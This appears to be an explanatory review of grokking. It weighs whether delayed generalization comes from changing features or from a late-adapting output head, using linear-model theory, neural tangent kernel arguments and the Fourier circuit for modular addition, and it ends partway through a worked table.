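# Does grokking come from a change in a network's features or from a late change in its output head?

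## Grokking and the two explanations of the delay

Grokking is a long delay between fitting and generalizing when a neural network is trained. Early on, the network answers nearly all its training examples correctly but does little better than guessing on other examples of the same task. Much later, after further training on the same data, its accuracy on the other examples rises too, often to 100 percent. A team at OpenAI described and named the effect in 2022.

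The plateau is the stretch in between, when training accuracy is near-perfect but accuracy on unseen examples is low. Researchers have looked for changes during the plateau in the network's features and in its output head. The features are the internal quantities that the network computes from an input, and the output head is the last layer, which turns those features into a score for each possible answer. Researchers disagree about which of the two holds generalization back.

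### The first report

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to complete tables of arithmetic operations. Their best-known run used division modulo 97. Dividing x by y modulo 97 means finding the number z from 0 to 96 for which y times z and x leave the same remainder when divided by 97. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, since y cannot be zero. The network trained on a random half of the entries and never on the other half, the held-out examples. Each number was given to the network as a separate symbol with no digits and no order, so the network had to learn how the numbers relate from the equations alone.

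Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 optimization steps. The network hardly generalized before step 100,000, and held-out accuracy took close to a million steps to reach the same level. The held-out loss, a finer measure of error than accuracy, rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell. This is an extreme case because the team picked the optimizer settings for this run to show how late generalization can begin.

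The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. For a table of products of permutations, with 25 to 30 percent of the entries in the training set, removing one percentage point of the entries raised the median time to 99 percent held-out accuracy by 40 to 50 percent. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy rise almost together, so there is little delay. On some tables, including x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalize in the training time allowed, even with 95 percent of the entries available for training.

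Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines the grokking delay as the ratio t_test / t_train, where t_train is the first step at which training accuracy reaches a threshold α, say 0.95, and t_test is the first step at which held-out accuracy does. In the division run, the delay is roughly a thousand. The ratio depends on α, and accuracy can make smooth progress look abrupt because it is itself a threshold measure.

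### Modular addition, loss and margin

Most later work uses modular addition, which maps a pair (a, b) to the remainder of a + b after division by a prime p. The full table has p² pairs. Zhao illustrates the problem with three training examples modulo 5: (1, 2) gives 3, (1, 4) gives 0 and (3, 4) gives 2. A lookup table that stores these answers and a network that computes the sum both fit the training data perfectly, but only the network can give the answer for (2, 4), which is 1. The held-out pairs come from the same finite table as the training pairs, so a failure on them cannot come from a shift in the kind of input.

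For each input x the network produces one score per possible answer, called a logit, and the answer with the highest logit is its prediction. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for an input with right answer y equals

log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)) − f_y(x),

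where f_c(x) is the logit of answer c. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, once exponentials have turned logits into probabilities. Suppose there are three possible answers with logits 2, 1 and 0, and the right one has the 2. The margin is 1, the probability 0.67 and the loss 0.41. Multiply all three logits by ten and the prediction stays the same, while the loss drops to about 0.00005.

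Training can keep changing a network's weights after the network gets every training pair correct, because its loss can still be above zero. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that such a network can have any loss between zero and log p, the loss of a uniform guess over p answers. For p = 31 that upper limit is about 3.43, and some of their networks classify every training pair correctly at a loss near 1.5.

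Weight decay also changes the weights, multiplying them at each step by a factor slightly below one. Weights stay large only if training on the loss keeps pushing them away from zero, so a long run favours solutions with small weights. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed for generalization, compared with most other changes they tried. However, grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in their million-step division run.

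Researchers study the plateau using checkpoints, each a saved copy of all the network's weights at one moment of training. They can then separate the parts of the saved network and reuse some of them for other purposes.

### Splitting the network in two

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, write the whole network as

f(x) = Wφ(x).

Here φ(x) is the vector of N features that the network computes just before its final linear layer, and W is a matrix with one row per possible answer. The logit of answer c is the dot product of row c with φ(x). If the final layer also adds a constant to each logit, those constants can be treated as an extra column of W, multiplied by a feature that always equals 1. In a plain multilayer network, φ(x) is the output of the last hidden layer. In a transformer, it is the final internal state at the position where the answer should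 appear, and W is called the unembedding.

Under this definition, the features are everything before the last layer, including the embeddings that represent the input symbols and all the attention and hidden layers. Some studies of "readout" instead include an entire multilayer decoder on the output side, so their results may not apply when the output head is a single matrix.

The features and the head do not train independently. Let e be the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct answer and zeros elsewhere. For one training example, the gradient of the cross-entropy is eφ(x)ᵀ with respect to the head's weights W, and Wᵀe with respect to the features φ(x). Each part's gradient thus depends on the current state of the other, so an experiment that holds one part fixed also changes how the other learns.

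### The two explanations as testable claims

According to the late-readout explanation, the features already support the general solution during the plateau, and the output head starts using them only later. One can test this by freezing the features at a checkpoint, replacing W with a new head fitted to the training labels, and scoring it on the held-out examples. If the explanation is right, this refitted head will have high held-out accuracy at some checkpoint well inside the plateau, while the network's own head will not.

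If grokking comes from a change in the network's features, no output head learned from the training labels can generalize until those features change. Refitted heads should therefore stay near chance on test data through the plateau and improve only as the network itself improves.

A single successful refit of the output head deep in the plateau refutes the feature-change explanation for that network. A failed refit is less conclusive, because a different fitting method or different settings might have found a head that works. The evidence that no such head exists gets stronger only as different methods keep failing.

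Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, gave an early form of the feature-change explanation, in which a network generalizes because of how its embeddings are arranged. In their simplified network, each number has an embedding, a trainable vector, and the network adds two embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder. Suppose training arranges the embeddings so that those of 5 and 9 add up to the same vector as those of 6 and 8. A decoder that has learned the answer for (6, 8) must then give the same, correct answer for (5, 9), even if that pair was not in the training data. In their transformer trained on modular addition, accuracy on unseen pairs also rose together with visible structure in the embeddings. This timing fits the explanation, but it does not establish whether φ(x) changed at the same time, because much computation lies between the embeddings at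 the input and the last layer.

A middle position, which may be the most natural, is that the features change first and the head follows after a lag. Chou and colleagues defend a version in which the features improve slowly from early on, while the head fits the training examples before the features can support a general answer. Refitting the head allows a rough division of the delay. Let t_refit be the step at which refitted heads first generalize. The time from t_train to t_refit is then attributed to the features, and the time from t_refit to t_test to the head. If one interval makes up nearly all of the delay, the matching explanation (feature change for the first, late readout for the second) is close to right. This division depends on the quality of the refit, and in some of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's networks the refitted head trails the network's own.

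### What a change of basis leaves alone

Take any invertible N × N matrix A, replace the features φ(x) by Aφ(x), and replace the head W by WA⁻¹. Then

(WA⁻¹)(Aφ(x)) = W(A⁻¹A)φ(x) = Wφ(x) = f(x).

Every logit is the same on every input, seen or unseen. If A is twice the identity, for example, the features double and the head halves, but the network's output doesn't change. So evidence that the head grew or that its rows changed direction doesn't show, on its own, that the head took over any part of the solution. The same goes for evidence that one particular feature became stronger.

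*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that if two models have identical output probabilities, and their features and head rows span all available dimensions, the models differ only by an invertible matrix of this kind and by one vector added to every row of the head. The added vector shifts all of an input's logits by the same amount, so it doesn't change the probabilities. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) similarly shows that, for a broader family of models, the learned features are unique up to an invertible linear map if the data meet a diversity condition.

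Claims about the split between features and head are meaningful only if they stay true when an invertible matrix A changes the features from φ(x) to Aφ(x). One such claim is that some linear head on the features gives the right answers, since if a head V works on φ(x), then VA⁻¹ works on Aφ(x). The result of refitting a head is mostly, but not entirely, unaffected by such changes. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan refit theirs by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights in the new head. Rotating the features doesn't affect the result, but stretching them can, because the head needs large weights to use a direction in which the features are tiny. Results that hold across several penalties are therefore more trustworthy.

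This worry is neither purely formal nor fatal, for two reasons. First, training depends on the basis. Weight decay acts on the sizes of weights, and the gradient to the features runs through W, so two networks with the same f can compute different functions after the next training step. Second, a network cannot reach every A by adjusting its own weights. If its last hidden layer outputs only non-negative numbers, as many do, it can generally only reorder the neurons and rescale them by positive factors. Language models allow an exact rescaling. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Read Out* that multiplying the gain and bias of the final normalization layer by any nonzero factors, one per coordinate, and dividing the columns of the unembedding by the same factors leaves every logit unchanged.

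### Four ways for a solution to be "already present"

Much of the disagreement about grokking arises because researchers can mean at least four things when they say that the solution is "already in" a network during the plateau.

The weakest is that an analyst who knows the task can see traces of the solution in the weights or activations. For modular addition, the traces are sines and cosines of the inputs, because those functions turn addition modulo p into a simple product. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan track the share of the variation in the features that depends only on a + b. To compute it, they need all p² pairs, including the held-out ones, and they need to know that the sum matters. The network is given neither. They add that a high share does not by itself imply that the features support correct predictions. Their measure can also change while the set of functions that a linear head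 could build from the features stays the same.

A stronger meaning is linear readability, in which a new output head generalizes from the frozen features after being fitted on the training labels alone. The late-readout explanation depends on this meaning.

The solution may instead be usable by a larger decoder with its own hidden layers. It is then hard to tell what the features contributed and what the decoder computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) observed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if features preserve all information about the input, a sufficiently expressive decoder with enough training data can learn any task from them. They tested this problem on features from the language model ELMo. A linear classifier identified a word's part of speech with 97.2 percent accuracy, and a classifier with a hidden layer reached 97.3 percent. They then assigned each word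 in the vocabulary a random label, which the features would not be expected to encode. The linear classifier reproduced 71.2 percent of these labels, and the larger one reproduced 92.8 percent. The larger classifier's slightly higher score on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about the features.

In the strongest sense, a solution is present when the network itself uses it, as shown by the accuracy of its own output head on held-out examples. In language models, He and colleagues similarly distinguish between information that is available, because a linear probe can decode it, and information that the model natively expresses. In this sense, no solution is present during the plateau, because the plateau is defined by low held-out accuracy.

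These meanings do not form a sequence in which each one implies the next. A network can use a solution that a particular refit fails to find, because joint training and ridge regression produce different heads from the same features. Visible waves may be too faint, or too mixed with other activity, for any head learned from the training labels to use.

### Why held-out labels must stay out of the fit

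When the features have many dimensions, there is nearly always some linear head that answers the held-out examples correctly. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's networks with p = 31 have 512 features, and the table has 961 pairs, 768 for training and 193 held out. If the 193 held-out feature vectors are linearly independent, as unstructured vectors in 512 dimensions would be, one can solve a system of linear equations to find a head that gives them any chosen scores, including scores for random answers. Even all 961 pairs do not constrain a head very much. For 961 points in general position in 512 dimensions, a plane through the origin can produce about 98 percent of all possible divisions into two groups.

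The accuracy of a head fitted with held-out labels therefore depends as much on the number of dimensions as on the quality of the features. If a head fitted on training labels alone does well on held-out pairs, the features must place those pairs near the right training pairs, in some sense that the fitting method can use.

Even then, a refit on plateau features needs the same refit on the untrained network as a control, because with enough training examples a refit may find the rule from features that training never shaped. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove a theorem about a very wide network in which the initial features already suffice to build every function on the table. The refit improves there because it selects a better predictor, with no gain in what the features can express. Probes need the same control. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026)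 could read certain remainders of a number as accurately from a randomly initialized encoder as from a trained one, because the last few input digits determine them.

### What each test can decide

Besides the refit, researchers can freeze one part of the network and train the other, combine parts from two checkpoints, or move a trained part into a fresh network. The table applies to interventions made during the plateau.

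| Test | Late-readout explanation predicts | Feature-change explanation predicts | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the head on training labels | High held-out accuracy before the network's own rise | Near chance until the features change | That the network will come to use the same solution; a failure covers only the fitting method used |
| Freeze the head, train the features | No jump, or a later one | The jump still comes | That the old features were inadequate, since features can also adapt to a fixed head |
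| Freeze the features, train the head | The jump still comes | No jump, however long training lasts | Whether a failure lies in the features or in slow training of the head |
| Swap parts between checkpoints, no retraining | Early features with the late head do well | Early features with the late head do badly | Anything about the parts, if the basis changed between checkpoints |
| Transplant plateau features into a fresh network | The new network generalizes with little delay | Only features from after the jump remove the delay | What the original network was using; a large new decoder may do the work itself |

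Freezing the head W is a weaker test than it looks, because a change of basis in the features can have the same effect on the logits as a better head. Suppose the features are good but point in directions that the frozen head ignores. Further training can rotate them until they line up with the head. The jump then occurs even though W is fixed, and an observer might credit new features when the existing ones had only rotated.

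The timing of a freeze matters just as much. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025), holding the embedding layer fixed during training suppressed grokking, so the network needed trained embeddings in that setting. This doesn't show whether the features were ready halfway through the plateau of an ordinary run, because a network with fixed embeddings never reaches that state. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) froze the embeddings and the unembedding about two thousand steps after the network had generalized, and accuracy remained high. That experiment is evidence about what keeps a solution stable, but the freeze came too late to test what delayed the solution.

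Transplanting a trained component is informative only when the recipient could not have learned the task without it. Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained new decoders for a different arithmetic task on top of frozen encoders. The trained encoder helped a lot when there were few training examples, but with many examples, a frozen random encoder led to the same final accuracy.

### A checkpoint swap with invented numbers

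*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) used a similar swap. It reset one layer of a trained network to its weights from an earlier checkpoint, left the other layers unchanged and, without retraining, measured how much performance fell. For grokking, the two parts to swap are the features φ and the output head W. Taking each part from either an early checkpoint on the plateau or a late one after the jump gives four combinations.

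In this example with invented numbers, a network has two features and is tested on one held-out question with two possible answers. With two answers, the head matters only through the difference between its row for the right answer and its row for the wrong one. The margin is the dot product of that difference with the features. The features are (2, 1) early in training and (3, 1) late, and the row difference is (−1, 1) early and (2, −2) late.

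| Invented margins | Early head (−1, 1) | Late head (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Early features (2, 1) | −1 | 2 |
| Late features (3, 1) | −2 | 4 |

The early network is wrong, with margin −1, and the late network is right, with margin 4. Replacing only the early head with the late one corrects the error, while replacing only the early features with the late ones does not help. Taken at face value, these results clearly support the late-readout explanation.

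He and colleagues split such a change exactly into three terms: the effect of the new features under the old head, the effect of the new head on the old features, and a joint term that exists only because both changed. Here the terms are −1, 3 and 3, which add up to the full gain of 5. The joint term can be the largest of the three, and it can't be attributed to the features or the head alone.

Renumbering the two neurons in the late checkpoint changes its features to (1, 3) and its row difference to (−2, 2). The network still computes the same function, and its margin is still 4.

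| Invented margins, late neurons renumbered | Early head (−1, 1) | Late head (−2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Early features (2, 1) | −1 | −2 |
| Late features (1, 3) | 2 | 4 |

The conclusion is now reversed, even though each network still computes what it did before. The early head now works with the late features, the late head fails on the early features, and the separate contributions are 3 for the features and −1 for the head.

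Neurons keep their order during a run, and two checkpoints of one run share more of their basis than two separately trained networks would. But the basis can still gradually rotate and rescale, and He and colleagues ran into this problem in Pythia-1B, a language model with public checkpoints. They took its internal states from an early step and tested whether the model preferred the right verb form, such as "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The early head chose correctly in 80.0 percent of cases, and the final head, applied to the same states, in 92.5 percent. After they rotated the final head to match the early one as closely as possible, its accuracy fell to 56.6 percent. The gain therefore depended on the final head's orientation, though the rotation could also have undone something the head had really learned. When they tested next-word prediction in ordinary text instead, a somewhat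 later head still beat the early one after alignment. A head swap that still shows a gain after alignment is much better evidence than one that hasn't been tested this way. Refitting a head on the early features is a natural addition to both tests because it doesn't require the checkpoints to share a basis.

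## Models in which only the output head, or only the features, can learn

Researchers have produced delayed generalization in models with fixed features, where only the output head learns, and in a network with a fixed output head, where only the features learn. These models are simple enough to analyse mathematically, so the cause of the delay is largely known in each. Either explanation can be correct, depending on the model, so nobody can tell by argument alone which one applies to a particular transformer.

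### A linear model that generalizes late

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied nearly the simplest possible case. The label for each input x is the dot product T·x, where T is a fixed "teacher" vector of d numbers. A "student" vector S starts at random values and learns by gradient descent to reproduce the labels. The inputs have independent, normally distributed entries, and the basic version has no label noise or weight decay. In the notation f(x) = Wφ(x), the features φ(x) are just x, and S is the head.

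Let D = S − T be the student's error. The held-out loss is the average of (D·x)² over all possible inputs, which vary equally in every direction. The training loss is the same average over n training examples only, and a finite sample always varies more in some directions than in others. If νᵢ is the average squared size of the training inputs along their i-th principal direction, and Dᵢ is the error in that direction, then

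training loss = Σ νᵢDᵢ², held-out loss = Σ Dᵢ².

After t steps of gradient descent with a small learning rate η, Dᵢ has shrunk in proportion to exp(−2ηνᵢt). The student therefore corrects its error slowly in directions where the training inputs barely vary. This error adds little to the training loss, which weights it by the small νᵢ, but it counts in full in the held-out loss.

Suppose there are 0.9 dimensions per training example, for instance d = 1,000 and n = 1,111. The values νᵢ then run from about 0.0026 to 3.8. At a learning rate of 0.01, the squared error shrinks by a factor of e in about 7 steps in the direction where the training inputs vary most and about 9,500 steps in the direction where they vary least.

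### How a threshold turns a smooth decline into a jump

This task has no discrete answers, so Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a chosen threshold ε. Because the errors are normally distributed, accuracy depends only on the loss L:

accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L)),

where erf is the error function from statistics. Accuracy is 8 percent when the loss is 100 times ε, 25 percent at 10 times ε, 68 percent at ε and 95 percent at a quarter of ε. Most of the rise happens over the last part of a long, smooth decline, and nothing about the training changes at that point.

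The delay is the time between the two losses reaching ε/4. For ε = 0.001 and the settings above, solving the late-time formulas that Levi and colleagues derive puts the training crossing near step 2,400 and the held-out crossing near step 23,000. The delay is about 20,000 steps. They also give a compact formula, with r for the number of dimensions per training example:

delay ≈ log(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²).

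This gives about 56,000 steps here, which is much too long, because the estimate holds only in the limit of very small ε. It still shows how the delay depends on r. With plenty of data, r is near zero and the delay vanishes, and as r approaches 1 the delay grows without bound. When r is above 1, the training inputs do not vary in some directions, so the student never corrects its error in those directions, and a share 1 − 1/r of the initial held-out loss remains.

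When r is below 1, a head refitted at step zero would already generalize in this model. The labels are noiseless and there are more examples than dimensions, so ordinary least squares recovers T exactly from the training data. The delay therefore comes entirely from the head, and the late-readout explanation is true by construction.

Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump is an artifact of how they define accuracy and involves no transition from memorization to understanding. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found the same problem in a different regression task, where a small network learns to imitate another. The same run appeared to grok or not depending on the accuracy threshold, while its training and held-out losses fell together throughout. The objection is weaker for classification, where the task itself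 sets the threshold at a margin of zero.

### Fixed features without the artifact

The delay can also appear in the loss itself. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that grokking occurs in linear regression on any fixed, bounded set of features that can express the target. The proof requires enough training examples, many more features than examples, random initial weights and a small amount of weight decay.

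Splitting the head's weights into two components shows the mechanism. One component affects the predictions on the training examples, and gradient descent adjusts it quickly. The other is orthogonal to all the training features, so training on those examples doesn't change it. Its random initial values spoil the held-out predictions until weight decay shrinks them. Each step multiplies this component by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, so the time to generalize scales as 1/(ηλ) and roughly doubles when the weight decay is halved.

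For Xu and colleagues' standard linear experiment, with 100 examples, 1,000 features, learning rate η = 1 and weight decay λ = 0.0001, their bounds imply that the training loss falls below 0.01 by about step 1,500, while the held-out loss stays above 0.01 until at least about step 12,000. A held-out loss below 0.01 is weak evidence of generalization here, because the target's average squared value is only 0.001 and a model that always answered zero would also reach it. The delay measures how long weight decay takes to erase the initial weights, which can happen without the model finding a rule.

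Xu and colleagues also trained a two-layer neural network whose hidden layer stayed frozen at its random initial weights, so only the output weights learned. The network had 10,000 hidden units, and they trained it on 100 examples to match the output of a single neuron. The held-out loss again fell long after the training loss, and the delay was longer with smaller weight decay.

Weight decay is not essential for grokking in such simple models either. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, built a classification task with two labels, +1 and −1, in which one input is the label multiplied by a small number, say 0.01, and so predicts the label perfectly. In one setup, 360 further inputs are pure noise, but with only 400 training examples their weights can combine to match most of the labels by chance. These weights adjust quickly because the noise inputs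 are large. The weight on the informative input grows slowly, over a time inversely proportional to the input's size, and held-out accuracy rises as this weight outgrows the noise. The prediction is the sign of the output, so there is no adjustable threshold. In this setup the model groks without weight decay, while a weight decay of 0.001 prevents it from reaching 95 percent held-out accuracy. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) manipulates the data in a similar way and reports that adding spurious dimensions to the inputs can widen the gap between fitting and generalizing.

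Gning and Dohmatob's model can be divided into features and head in more than one way, because the coefficient on the informative input is a product uv of two trained numbers. If u counts as part of the features, the feature grows during training, but if the whole product counts as the head, the features stay fixed. Either way, the information is available from the start. With fewer inputs than examples, refitting the head without a penalty on large weights would find it immediately. A strong penalty could prevent this, because the new head needs a weight of 100 on an input of size 0.01.

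Another result from a linear model is weaker evidence about grokking. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) trained a linear classifier with a constant term, or bias, on two separable classes. If one class has more of the training points closest to the boundary, training pushes the boundary off centre. The bias settles at a constant value while the other weights grow only logarithmically, so the boundary takes extremely long to move back. Accuracy on ordinary test points reached 100 percent within about 100 passes through the data, but accuracy on test points deliberately placed close to the boundary took about 100,000 passes to recover. Vedantam and colleagues say that they do not observe grokking in its usual form.

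### The neural tangent kernel and lazy training

The feature-change explanation has its best-known theory in the work of Kumar and colleagues, which relies on the neural tangent kernel. This kernel measures how a training step on one example changes the output on another. For a network with one output f and weights w, it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that raises the output for x′ also raises it for x. In Levi's linear model the gradient is x itself, so K(x, x′) = x·x′, and it never changes. In a neural network the gradients depend on the current weights, so the kernel can change during training.

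Training is lazy when the weights move so little that the kernel stays almost constant, and rich when the kernel changes substantially. In lazy training, the network behaves like a linear model whose fixed features are the gradients at initialization. Kumar and colleagues propose that a grokking network first fits its training data lazily, with features poorly suited to the task, and generalizes later when it learns better ones.

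To control laziness, they subtract the untrained network's output from the network's output and multiply the result by a number α. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the labels, so the kernel barely changes. They also divide the learning rate by α² to keep the initial speed of fitting the same. Large initial weights make training lazy too, which is how they explain earlier reports of grokking on images of handwritten digits.

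All layers can train in the lazy regime, each by a small amount, so lazy training is not the same as training only the head. The gradient ∇f(x) has one entry for every weight in the network, whereas φ(x) contains only the inputs to the last layer. A transition from lazy to rich training is therefore not necessarily a transition from learning in the head to learning in the features.

### A network with a fixed head

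Kumar and colleagues' main experiment makes this difference concrete, because they fixed the output weights at 1 throughout. The inputs are random vectors with D components, and the target is ½(β·x)², which depends on the input only along one direction β. The network has N hidden units:

f(x) = (α/N) Σ g(wᵢ·x), with g(h) = h + (c/2)h².

Only the hidden weight vectors wᵢ learn, by plain gradient descent without weight decay. The constant c sets how strongly the initial network responds to quadratic functions such as the target.

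Multiplying out the sum gives a linear part, α w̄·x, and a quadratic part, (αc/2) xᵀMx, where w̄ is the average of the wᵢ and M is the average of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ. At the start, w̄ is near zero and M is near the identity matrix, so the hidden units respond to all input directions alike. To reproduce the target, the network needs w̄ = 0 and M proportional to ββᵀ, so that its quadratic part responds only to the input's component along β.

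The initial kernel is much better at learning linear functions than quadratic ones. Its strength is of order 1/D for linear functions and 1/D² for most quadratic ones, so a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn the target. A network that adapts its hidden weights can learn it from a number closer to D. Kumar and colleagues used training sets between these sizes. The network first fitted the labels partly with a linear function, which is useless for a purely quadratic target, and its held-out loss rose. After roughly 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, the hidden weights began to align with β and the held-out loss fell.

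Late learning in the head cannot explain this delay, because the head was fixed throughout training. It is also unlikely that the network already had good features that only needed to rotate to align with the head. The initial hidden units are random and have no preferred direction, and the training set is too small to identify β among all quadratic functions, so a new head trained on those units would have much the same shortage of data. When Kumar and colleagues trained the output weights as well, the delay and the loss curves were similar.

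The delay in this experiment also depends on α and c. Raising α lengthens the delay, though a fully lazy network never generalizes well. A small enough α removes the delay. Raising c makes the initial kernel suit the target better and shortens the delay. The overall size of the weights increased during the run, so shrinking weights cannot be a general cause of grokking.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) suggests that grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. Once the training loss is exactly zero, its gradient is also zero, so without weight decay the weights can no longer change. Kumar and colleagues' network can still grok without weight decay because its training loss is low but not zero when the hidden weights begin to align.

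### How far the theory carries over to modular addition

Kumar and colleagues applied the same scaling to a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with weight decay. Increasing α lengthened the delay, and reducing it to 0.15 eliminated the delay. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) similarly removes the delay in two-layer networks on modular addition by shrinking the initial weights. It argues theoretically that networks that learn features can generalize on this task from fewer examples than the early kernel needs.

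Changing α alters how every layer trains, so it doesn't cleanly separate the role of the features from that of the head. Kumar and colleagues also compared the transformer's loss with that of its linearized version and found that the two losses diverged early, even though the transformer grokked. They take this as evidence that a switch from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed generalization but not necessary. Chou and colleagues also found that the features improve gradually during the plateau, which conflicts with a strict switch.

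### Weight decay as a cause of late feature learning

Kumar and colleagues did not explain what makes the features change once the network has fitted its data. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) answer this in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* for homogeneous networks trained with squared loss and weight decay. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. The power is 2 for a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units and no biases.

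Weight decay keeps such a network from matching its training labels exactly, even when every prediction is correct. Suppose the kernel has stopped changing for the moment, and let Λ be its strength for one component of the target. The fraction of that component still missing from the output is

2λ / (Λ + 2λ),

where λ is the weight decay, suitably normalized. With 2λ = 0.01, the network misses about 1 percent of a component with strength 1, but half of a component with strength 0.01. The largest relative errors thus remain exactly where the current kernel is weak.

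These remaining errors then change the kernel. They can increase Λ for a component that matters to the task, which lets the network express more of that component, while weight decay reduces Λ. If the increase outweighs the decay, the held-out margins eventually become positive. Accuracy can jump even though Λ grows smoothly, because many held-out examples may cross a margin of zero at about the same value of Λ. The theory follows one component at a time and assumes, rather than derives, that the remaining error strengthens the kernel in that component's direction.

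Pracher and colleagues checked part of this on addition modulo 97. Periodic patterns in the kernel, which match the sines and cosines that solve the task, sharpened between steps 3,000 and 20,000, though training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that time. They also trained an 84-by-90 grid of networks on addition modulo 23, varying the learning rate η and the weight decay λ. Among the networks that grokked, the time at which held-out accuracy began to rise was proportional to 1/(ηλ), as predicted. The same was true of a smaller grid of transformers.

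That timing cannot confirm feature learning, as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge, because Xu and colleagues derived the same 1/(ηλ) for models with fixed features. The changing patterns in the kernel are better evidence, but the kernel includes gradients with respect to the head's weights as well as those of the hidden layer. In a network with one hidden layer, it can grow because of growth in either the hidden activations or the output weights. The theory explains why learning continues after the fit, but it does not determine how much of the delay comes from φ(x) and how much from W.

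### The missing run with a frozen head

The direct way to extend Kumar and colleagues' experiment would be to freeze the head of an ordinary multilayer network or transformer at its random initial values and train everything else on modular addition. No such experiment appears to have been published for any algorithmic task. The freeze in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* began only after the network had generalized.

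A network whose output head is frozen at random values would probably still generalize. If it has at least as many features as possible answers, a random head can produce any set of logits from some feature vector, so freezing the head rules out no solution in principle. A useful test would compare the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, with and without the freeze. If the delay stayed the same, slow learning in the head could not be its main cause. If it shrank, one would have to check whether the network generalized earlier or took longer to fit its training data, since freezing the head also removes a quick way to memorize.

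### What simple models can establish about transformers

The simple models prove that neither changing features nor a changing head is necessary for delayed generalization. They cannot identify its cause in a transformer, because their designs determine in advance which part of the network can produce it. Levi and colleagues' student receives features from which a linear head can already compute every label, and Kumar and colleagues' main network has no head that could learn late.

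Modular addition differs from the linear models because a linear head cannot solve it from the separate symbols for a and b alone. The head's logit for answer c would be a sum u_c(a) + v_c(b). Over the whole addition table, the logits of the correct answers add up to the sum of all the u and v values, and so do the logits of the answers that are one too high. The correct logit therefore cannot be the higher of the two for every pair (a, b).

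A network must therefore combine a and b nonlinearly before its last layer. Random hidden units already do this to some extent. Researchers have to measure whether a particular transformer's features are good enough during its plateau, because that depends on its architecture, its training set and what it has learned so far.

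## Modular addition in a transformer: a circuit that forms before accuracy rises

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one small transformer adds modulo 113, then looked for the same method in checkpoints from earlier in training. They found signs of it thousands of steps before held-out accuracy rose. The idea that a network makes hidden progress while held-out accuracy is flat comes largely from this work.

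The transformer has a single layer, with attention followed by 512 hidden neurons. It reads a, b and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues trained it with weight decay on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs, using all the training pairs at every step. It fitted the training pairs within about 1,400 steps and generalized after roughly 10,000.

### Addition as rotation

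The network treats each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The number a then has the angle wa, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. An angle that passes a full turn starts again from zero, which takes care of the remainder. The computation has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
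2. The attention and the hidden neurons multiply these values to get the waves of the sum: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The head gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)).
4. The head adds up these scores over several frequencies.

The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the remainder of a + b, because the angle w(a+b−c) is then a whole number of turns.

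The pair (2, 4) modulo 5 has the answer 1. At frequency 1, each unit is 72 degrees. So 2 becomes 144 degrees, with cosine −0.81 and sine 0.59, and 4 becomes 288 degrees, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.81)(0.31) − (0.59)(−0.95) = 0.31 and a sine of (0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.95. These are the cosine and sine of 72 degrees, the angle for 1. The head then multiplies this cosine and sine by its own two numbers for each answer.

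| Answer c | Head row at frequency 1 (cos, sin) | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 1 | (0.31, 0.95) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | (−0.81, 0.59) | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 3 | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 4 | (0.31, −0.95) | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

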